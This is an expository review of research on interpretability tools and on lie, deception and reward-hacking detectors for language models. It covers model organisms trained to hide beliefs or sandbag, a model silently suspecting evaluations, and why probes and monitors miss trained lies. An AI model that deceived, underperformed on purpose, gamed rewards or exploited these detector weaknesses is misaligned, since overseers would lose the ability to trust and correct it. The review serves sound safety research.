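Feature frequency partly explains the gap. With the probabilities they used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE that learns only those already explains much of the variance. As with the probe that captured only the continent, a small share of the information can account for a large share of the variance. But even when every feature was equally common, the three SAEs other than TopK recovered almost none of the features and still explained about 67% of the variance, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. For safety work, the rare features may be the ones that matter, since a model might seldom use a feature for deceiving its overseers.

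Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. They froze the decoder's directions at random values in one version and froze the encoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched the trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAEs. Using a short description of a latent, a language model could predict with 88% accuracy when the latent would be active, compared with 90%. The soft-frozen SAEs did as well or better at causal editing, which tests whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

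However, a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction that starts out perpendicular to a useful feature can still turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6, far above the near-zero cosines of random directions in such a large space. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse on some measures. They explained only about 60% of the variance, and they scored about 0.6 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. They came closest to trained SAEs when a classifier detected a concept from a single latent, where the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at 70% accuracy. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept by chance.

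Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right, because several popular scores in their results were barely different for learned directions and partly random ones, and a better score might still separate the two.

### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each latent and scored how well the descriptions predicted where the latent was active. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new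 random vector every time it appeared, so consistent word vectors seem to be enough to produce latents that are easy to describe.

The latents did differ in what they responded to. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. A latent that is active only on the word "bank" is easy to describe but gives little evidence of what the network has learned.

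Other measures distinguish trained from random networks better. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs did much better on most measures, especially at detecting known concepts from a few latents. They again had only a slight advantage on automatic descriptions, and the random model's SAEs did better on one test of targeted edits.

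### Features that do not come back

If a latent corresponds to something real in the network, a second SAE trained on the same network should find it too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to the 500-million-token ones on loss recovered and several other tests. But when they paired the latents of one Gemma-2-2B SAE with those of its 500-million-token counterpart, only 2% matched closely after training on 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million.

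Reconstruction can also stop improving while further training is still making features more repeatable. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, in a small transformer that does modular arithmetic, the reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the agreement between SAEs that started from different random weights kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

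Defenders of SAEs have a partial answer. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and others, which found that the features that don't repeat across SAEs contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do repeat. Two SAEs may therefore represent the same plane with different pairs of directions. On this view, a claim about the plane can survive even when a claim about one latent cannot, so someone who finds "the deception latent" in one SAE should check that another SAE has it.

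The post on SAE errors still calls SAEs the best unsupervised way to find meaningful directions in language models, though it says newer designs have made no progress on the error term.

### Why leftover error ruins a proof

The tolerable error shrinks much further when the goal is a guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned explanations of small networks into proofs of a minimum accuracy. Each of the 151 one-layer transformers read four numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. The networks learned to attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and to copy the number they attended to. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

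The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. A good explanation shortens the proof by grouping inputs that the network processes the same way, but the proof must also cover what the explanation leaves out. Running a network on an SAE's reconstruction shows how, on typical inputs, dropping the leftover affects the network. A proof must instead assume that the leftover takes the most harmful values.

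| What the proof uses | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it checks every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into three paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation of each path | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Simplified matrices for attention and the direct path from input to output | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the leftover | 2²² | 0.0003% |

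The networks are equally accurate in every row. In the matrix that sets how much attention each number gets, the explained component is about 600 times as large as the next one. The matrix has at most 32 components, so the leftover ones together make up less than 0.01% of its squared size. For a probe or an SAE, this would be a nearly perfect fit.

The guarantee collapses because it has to cover the worst case, in which all the errors add up, whereas typical errors mostly cancel. Suppose a hundred unexplained terms each shift an output by about 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, the total is typically about 0.1. If nobody knows how they are related, the proof has to allow for a total of 1.0. The allowance grows again whenever one part of the network feeds another. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. Finding structure in the unexplained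 terms, even just a reason why they cannot all shift the output in the same direction, would permit a tighter limit.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test for any causal explanation of a network, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. The test is demanding, so a failed proof may mean only that the explanation was too loose for a guarantee, and it could still be good enough to predict what the network usually does.

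### Explaining an activation in words

An SAE's latents still need labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the latents with ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor succeeds.

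This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from that style. Training on the summaries alone gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. With an explained variance of 0.7, the typical error is still 55% of an activation's typical distance from the average activation.

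To test for hidden codes, they also shuffled the paragraphs, reworded them, or translated them into French. None of these changes reduced the explained variance much, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words mean.

The texts contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean royal history, the verbaliser named a historical record that the passage never mentioned. Such claims are easy to check against the passage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check them in bulk. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. These checks cover only claims about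 the input, since no passage can confirm a claim about what the model believes or intends.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test for such claims because a text can pick out an activation without describing it correctly, just as "the Swede in the red coat" can pick out the right person at a party even if he is Danish. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which a scoring model scored the true account of an activation higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. The model scored the true account higher than fluent rewrites of it with one, two or four claims made false only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

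Better reconstruction does not reliably fix this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B through training. Results on all their tests improved at first, but some then declined while reconstruction kept improving. One of these tested whether the text revealed how the model had solved a maths problem. The limited space in each text probably went to details more useful to the reconstructor than to an auditor. A short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the texts substantially more accurate, but longer use of this reward made them vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead trained the reconstructor to predict the range of activations that fit a text. This kept the texts as useful and slowed the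 growth in false claims.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Because the texts are unreliable, the auditors treated them as sources of hypotheses and looked for other evidence. The strength of that evidence varied by case.

The best-supported case concerned early versions of the model that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA texts mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before any obvious clue in the question. They suggested that the model was convinced the user was really a Russian speaker. The auditors suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers, and they later found such data. This is good evidence because the hypothesis made a prediction that they could check outside the network, and they might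 easily have found no such data.

In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. To check, the auditors used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", computed before the tool ran, contributed more than one for "ends in 92".

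Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited the texts to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. They took the text for the activation at the end of a line that invited the rhyme "rabbit", changed it to be about a mouse, and pushed the activation along the difference between the original and edited reconstructions. The model then switched to rhyming with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But when they replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the choice of layer may explain the failure.

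The hardest claim to corroborate was that the model sometimes suspected a test without saying so. The auditors read NLA texts at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any text mentioned being evaluated. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. The rate rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the test questions more realistic.

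Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but object that it need not be a belief. A state that responds to artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way. The steering result is some evidence against this objection, since the auditors built the steering direction from a statement that the model was being tested, not from artificial wording. But the result may show only that the verbaliser can read back an idea the auditors had inserted.

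The method can also miss suspicion that is explicit in the model's output. In a test that gave the model an incentive to blackmail an engineer, suspicion of an evaluation appeared more often in the model's output than in the NLA texts. The texts covered only fifty points in a long answer, but even those from right next to the explicit suspicion did not include it.

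## Truth and deception probes on new data

A probe may fit one dataset well because it tracks a different property that varies with the label only in that dataset, as with the hypothetical truth probe that failed on negated sentences. Held-out examples from the same dataset cannot reveal this mistake, because the two properties vary together there too. Revealing it requires data in which they don't, and to build such data a researcher has to guess what the other property might be.

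### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to find out what individual neurons, the single numbers in BERT's final activations, represent. For each neuron, they looked up the ten sentences that gave it the highest value. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora asked what songs meant. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only the Quora data might have concluded that the neuron represented song titles.

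Neuron 221 was typical. Two people independently found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons. The neurons averaged about 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets. The top sentences for random directions showed patterns just as often (27 of 33), while randomly chosen sets of sentences rarely did (4 of 29).

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be near neighbours with something in common, and those neighbours differ between datasets. Some directions had a more stable meaning. Within one dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they checked showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation increased. Only 1.9% of pairs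 showed such a trend in all four datasets, though almost none would by chance.

### Searching for knowledge without labels

Researchers would most like a truth probe for questions that no human can answer, where there are no labels to train on. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs none. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and saves an activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe cannot simply read the last word. A linear probe assigns the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

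loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

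Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The most promising result came from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. When its prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. A probe that detects a model's knowledge should stay accurate when the model's output contradicts that knowledge. The misleading examples did not affect most of the other models, so those models could not provide the same test.

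The weakness of CCS is that nothing in its loss refers to truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of a question, there is a probe that tracks that property and has a loss of zero. For example, a probe could output 1 and 0 for the two texts when the question has an even number of words, and 0 and 1 when it has an odd number. The proof shows only that such probes exist. They might not be linear, or training might never find them.

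Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it film reviews to classify as positive or negative and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many of the 50 training runs CCS instead separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts perfectly. The direction must have responded to the combination of the added word and the proposed label, because both texts for a question end in the same word and a detector of "Banana" alone could not give them the opposite answers that the loss requires. Even that arbitrary combination was therefore linearly decodable.

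Other distractions were more realistic. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt in another task described her views only in general terms, CCS still learned her opinion on the items about companies in nearly half of the runs. Simpler methods, such as taking the direction along which the paired activations differ most, made much the same mistakes. This suggests that CCS finds whatever is most prominent. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", and CCS then relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge.

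Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, added a useful control for CCS. They tested 16 models on pairs of harmful and safe statements, and in some pairs replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt". Scores fell in the models whose activations had separated the pairs well, as expected if the probe responds to negation. But the labels were "harmful" and "safe", so a probe could do well by tracking which statements people approve of, regardless of what the model represents as true.

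### Truth probes and the word "not"

Training a probe with labels rules out most arbitrary properties, but the probe may still have learned any property that matches the labels throughout the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier set of truth probes on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. They trained the probes on several topics and tested them on one left out. Accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts but 37% to 41% on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Without the test on negated facts, the first result would look like good evidence that the probes detect truth in general.

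A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored 17% to 19%, so these probes did respond to negation, but too weakly or in the wrong way. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth.

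Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blame the models instead. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, for six topics and eight Llama models. The probes failed on every topic in the two smallest Llama-2 models and succeeded on all six in the most capable model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The trend is plausible, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a very low bar. The choice of layer may also explain part of the disagreement. Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layers of their model, whereas Bao and colleagues chose the layer that best separated true from false statements in a set that included negated ones.

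Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Their AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. This shows that the probes detect something the model learned in training, but it doesn't show that the model learned to represent truth.

One fix is to train the probe on data that includes the problematic variation. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites made probes transfer better. This works for variations the researcher has thought of, but even superficial ones can matter. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on plain text and applied it to statements in chat format. In their Llama model, accuracy fell to chance at layers 24 to 30, though the probe still worked at deeper layers.

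### Probes for deception

A deception probe has to detect whether the model is misleading someone in what it is saying now, which is harder than a truth probe's task. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Their main training set paired factual statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe had to rely on the model's state while it was still producing the answer. A second training set used short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. They scored each response by averaging the probe's output over the response's tokens.

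A deception probe was reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive responses with its alarm threshold set so that 1% of ordinary responses would trigger it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for individual tokens, when it should have used the average score of each response. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive responses caught in the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. This drop means the correct threshold must be higher, so the original one had let more than 1% of ordinary responses trigger an alarm. AUROC would not have revealed the mistake, because it does not depend on a threshold.

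A deeper worry is that the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction to be honest or dishonest, since that instruction matches the label perfectly in the training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility and several others. They had three models answer questions as 15 characters who would get the answer wrong, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and again as an ordinary assistant. They first scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it. Then they scored both answers after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated the label.

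Three further tests set truth against another property:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
- **A character's belief.** The prompt says, for instance, that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express this belief.
- **Compliance.** The true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one obeys it. If the model must use square brackets, "(13)" may be right and "[11]" wrong.

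The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes they compared. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score the false answer higher than the true one.

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer's own prompt | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
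| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second and third rows show the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The one trained on instructions fell from 0.862 to slightly below chance when both answers followed the same prompt. The role-play probe did better. On compliance, the scores of every earlier probe in the table favored the false answer, often strongly. Models normally follow their instructions and tell the truth at the same time, so ordinary training data do little to train a probe to distinguish the two.

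The last row shows the repair that von Klinski and colleagues propose. They added training questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so that the obedient and likely answer was the false one. As they point out, perfect scores on the tests of likelihood and compliance are then no surprise. The 0.976 is more impressive, since the training data contained none of the characters. But on the newer model Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three further tests, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, probably because of some unknown property that the three tests do not cover.

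### Who decides what counts as a lie

Researchers disagree about which statements to label as lies, so these labels are less secure than the earlier ones seemed. When a model playing a flat-earther gives a false answer, Von Klinski and colleagues label it a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false when it makes it. If a model sincerely takes on a character's beliefs, a probe that classifies its false answer as honest is wrong under the first definition but right under the second, and better probes or more data can't resolve this difference.

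Researchers cannot observe a model's beliefs directly, so they infer them from behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) relies on lies from Liars' Bench, a widely used collection. In each lie it uses, the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The correct answers are reasonable evidence that the model knew better, though they come from a different context than the lies. Deception also includes more than lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which a detector of falsehoods would miss.

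Besides adding noise, mistaken labels can make the wrong probe look best if the errors are systematic. Cooney and colleagues checked a part of Liars' Bench that treats a model's wrong answer to a dangerous question as a possible lie if the model answers the question correctly when nothing suggests harm. A second model disputed the official answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disputed lie was really a sincere and correct answer, a perfect lie detector would catch only 66% of the labelled lies. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest responses, would be at most 83%, while a probe that tracked the faulty answer key would score 100%.

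A probe trained on labels known to be correct can also fail to measure what its user needs to know. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems, so they knew which contexts contained an error. Linear probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models and settings. The same probes performed at about chance when used to predict which errors would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The researchers had trained them only to detect errors, so another probe might predict wrong answers successfully. But these probes give an operator no reliable way to judge whether a detected error will make the final answer wrong.

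### Model organisms that may not be lying

The lies that matter most for safety are ones a model has acquired in training, perhaps to hide a goal. Such models are not readily available, so researchers deliberately train models to behave this way, called model organisms. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believe the opposite of what they say. A model that has learned to deny knowing the user's gender might know it and lie, or it might produce the denial as a reflex, with no internal sense that it is false. The creators of one set of organisms trained to underperform wrote that these "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging."

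The choice of base model makes this harder to settle. Many organisms start from Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even before any such training. Its answers to 22 yes-or-no questions included four false confessions, one of them to a hidden objective. On another set of questions, its rate of false confessions to hidden behaviours was 17.5% to 20%, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. If an organism built from Llama lacks knowledge of its own secret, a detector that finds no lie may be correct. Earlier results on these organisms, whether good or bad, are therefore hard to interpret.

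Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they reply. The organisms cover seven hidden behaviours, such as believing that the user is a woman and denying it, or deliberately failing at maths questions in English. For each behaviour, they wrote a prompt describing it, collected the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions, had another model edit these lightly, and trained the organism on the edited responses without the prompt. When someone asks about the hidden behaviour, the organism states the truth in its reasoning and denies it in its reply.

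They kept only lies where the reasoning clearly showed the belief. But training had included such reasoning, so an organism might repeat it without holding the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected tasks outside the training data. Translating "I was very pleased" into French, for example, requires choosing between masculine and feminine forms. The gender organisms acted on the secret in 60% of such tests for one base model and 78% for the other. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. An organism could complete any of these tests without using the belief, so even one that fully held it could score below 100%.

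### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

The study compared four lie detectors:

- **A judge.** The language model GPT-5.5 Pro reads the reasoning and the reply and rates how likely a lie is.
- **The Goldowsky-Dill probe.** This follows the version trained on honest and dishonest instructions.
- **A did-you-lie probe.** The researchers ask the model whether its last message was a lie, and the probe reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer.
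- **Unrelated questions.** A classifier looks at how the model answers 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie.

To test lying on instruction, they used trivia questions that each model normally answers correctly, with 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. They tested 31 open models with between 2 billion and about a trillion parameters. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This would help monitoring if the pattern holds for future models.

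On the trained organisms, the detectors that do not read the reasoning did much worse:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues retrained each detector on every organism, so the drop does not come from applying old probes to changed weights. To find the cause, they put the gender secret in an ordinary Qwen model's prompt instead of training it into the model. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was still at chance, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie. The did-you-lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that the training had concealed the lie from this probe.

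Part of the failure comes from the threshold. The Goldowsky-Dill probe has an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it scores a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. If both sets of scores were roughly normal with the same spread, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The threshold used, which was set on ordinary chat responses, gave 0.52. A threshold fitted to known lies would recover some of that difference, but an auditor looking for an unknown lie has no examples of it to fit a threshold to.

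The judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly an artefact of how they verified the beliefs. They selected only lies that the model had admitted in its reasoning, which the judge reads. Any test that requires proof that a model believes the opposite of what it says has a similar problem, because it can include only lies that at least one method can already detect.

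The organisms also come from only two closely related models, and their lies began as instructions in a prompt, so lies that emerge from ordinary training might look different inside the model. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, although they may be useful as one auditing tool among several. Detectors other than probes can also transfer poorly. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to judge whether other models were lying, but on unfamiliar kinds of lie these judges barely beat judges that were only prompted.

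### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) provides more favourable evidence, though Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the developers wanted, for instance by copying an answer key. Goodfire found a direction that accompanies this behaviour by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. It reports that probes for this signal generalise well beyond their training data and detect hacks missed by monitors that read the model's reasoning.

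To show what the direction means, Goodfire looked for the web text that activates it most. One passage describes computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another describes an image model that cheated by hiding information in its output. Top examples also made BERT's neuron 221 look like a detector of song titles, but that neuron's meaning changed when the dataset changed. Goodfire's evidence is better in this respect, because the direction came from code and kept a related meaning in ordinary prose.

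The labels are also partly easier to check, because a copied solution, unlike a belief, leaves a trace in the transcript. But Goodfire's description of hacking also covers models that recognise an evaluation or reason about hidden tests, and Goodfire counts hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. Such runs contain a lot of text about tests and scores, and a direction for that topic would be active in them whether or not the model regards its behaviour as cheating. Comparing runs that discuss the hidden tests and then solve the task honestly with runs that discuss them and cheat would help show whether a direction tracks the topic or the model's view that it is cheating.

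## How much error a safety decision can bear

Even a probe that tracks the right property on every kind of data will misjudge some cases. Whether that matters depends on what people do with its output. Anyone planning to act on a probe needs to know what share of the bad cases it catches and what share of the harmless cases it flags.

### From separation to false alarms

Suppose a deception probe gives each conversation one score, and the scores of honest and deceptive conversations form two bell curves of equal width. Let d be the distance between their centres, in standard deviations. If we draw one conversation of each kind at random, the difference between their scores has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

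AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of honest conversations lies 2.33 standard deviations above their centre, so

detection at 1% false alarms = Φ(d − 2.33)

For d = 3, the AUROC is about 0.98 and the probe catches 75% of deceptive conversations.

In a million conversations of which 100 are deceptive, this probe catches about 75 and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 134 is real. On a test set that was half deceptive, 99% of its alarms would have been real. A higher threshold can make half the alarms real, but the probe then catches only about 11 of the 100. To catch 75 with no more than 75 false alarms, the probe would need a d of about 4.5, or an AUROC near 0.999.

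| d | AUROC | R² on a half-deceptive test set | Caught at 1% false alarms | False alarms per million if the probe catches 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 9% | 372,000 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 37% | 92,000 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.69 | 75% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 95% | 440 |
| 4.5 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 99% | 65 |

The R² column treats the label as 0 or 1 and predicts it linearly from the score. Between d = 3 and d = 4.5, R² rises by only 0.15, but false alarms fall by a factor of about 150. R² also depends on how common deception is. If p is the share of deceptive conversations,

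R² = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

For the probe with d = 3, this gives 0.69 when half the conversations are deceptive and 0.0009 when one in 10,000 is.

Real scores rarely follow bell curves exactly, and the far tail determines the number of false alarms. Suppose a user is writing a spy novel in one of every thousand honest conversations, and these conversations always trigger the alarm. They lower the AUROC by about 0.001 but add 1,000 false alarms per million honest conversations. An operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 75 per million, she needs about 40,000 honest conversations with no false alarms.

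### When averaging over tokens helps

A probe can score every token of a response, and averaging those scores often increases the separation. If the errors at different tokens are independent, averaging n tokens multiplies d by √n. Twenty-one tokens with a d of 1 each would then be enough to reach 4.5. But if the errors at any two tokens in a conversation have a correlation of ρ, then

d after averaging = d / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

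With a d of 1 per token and a ρ of 0.2, averaging over a hundred tokens raises d to 2.19, and no number of tokens can raise it above 2.24. Averaging doesn't remove the errors that tokens share, which come from something affecting the whole conversation, such as its topic, its language or an instruction to play a character. Averaging over a whole chapter of the spy novel therefore makes the score steadier without correcting the error the chapter's tokens share.

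Averaging can also hide a short lie. If only 10 tokens in a 1,000-token response carry the signal, each with a d of 1 and independent errors, the average over the response has a separation of 0.32. Averaging only those ten tokens would give 3.2, but the operator doesn't know which ten they are. She could use the highest token score instead, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate per token, a hundred independent tokens would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time.

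### Leads, rankings and supporting evidence

A researcher who uses a probe to generate hypotheses can tolerate a lot of error if she tests them another way. If one lead in twenty is right and each takes an hour to check, a real finding takes about twenty hours. Anthropic's auditors used their unreliable text explanations of Claude Opus 4.6 in this way. Systematic errors are worse than random ones here, because a probe that never responds to one kind of misbehaviour will never produce leads about it.

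Ranking cases for human review also tolerates many false alarms. If reviewers read only the 1,000 conversations, out of the million, that the probe with d = 3 scores highest, they will find about 46 of the 100 deceptive ones. With a probe with d = 2, they would still find about 14. A random 1,000 would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including any.

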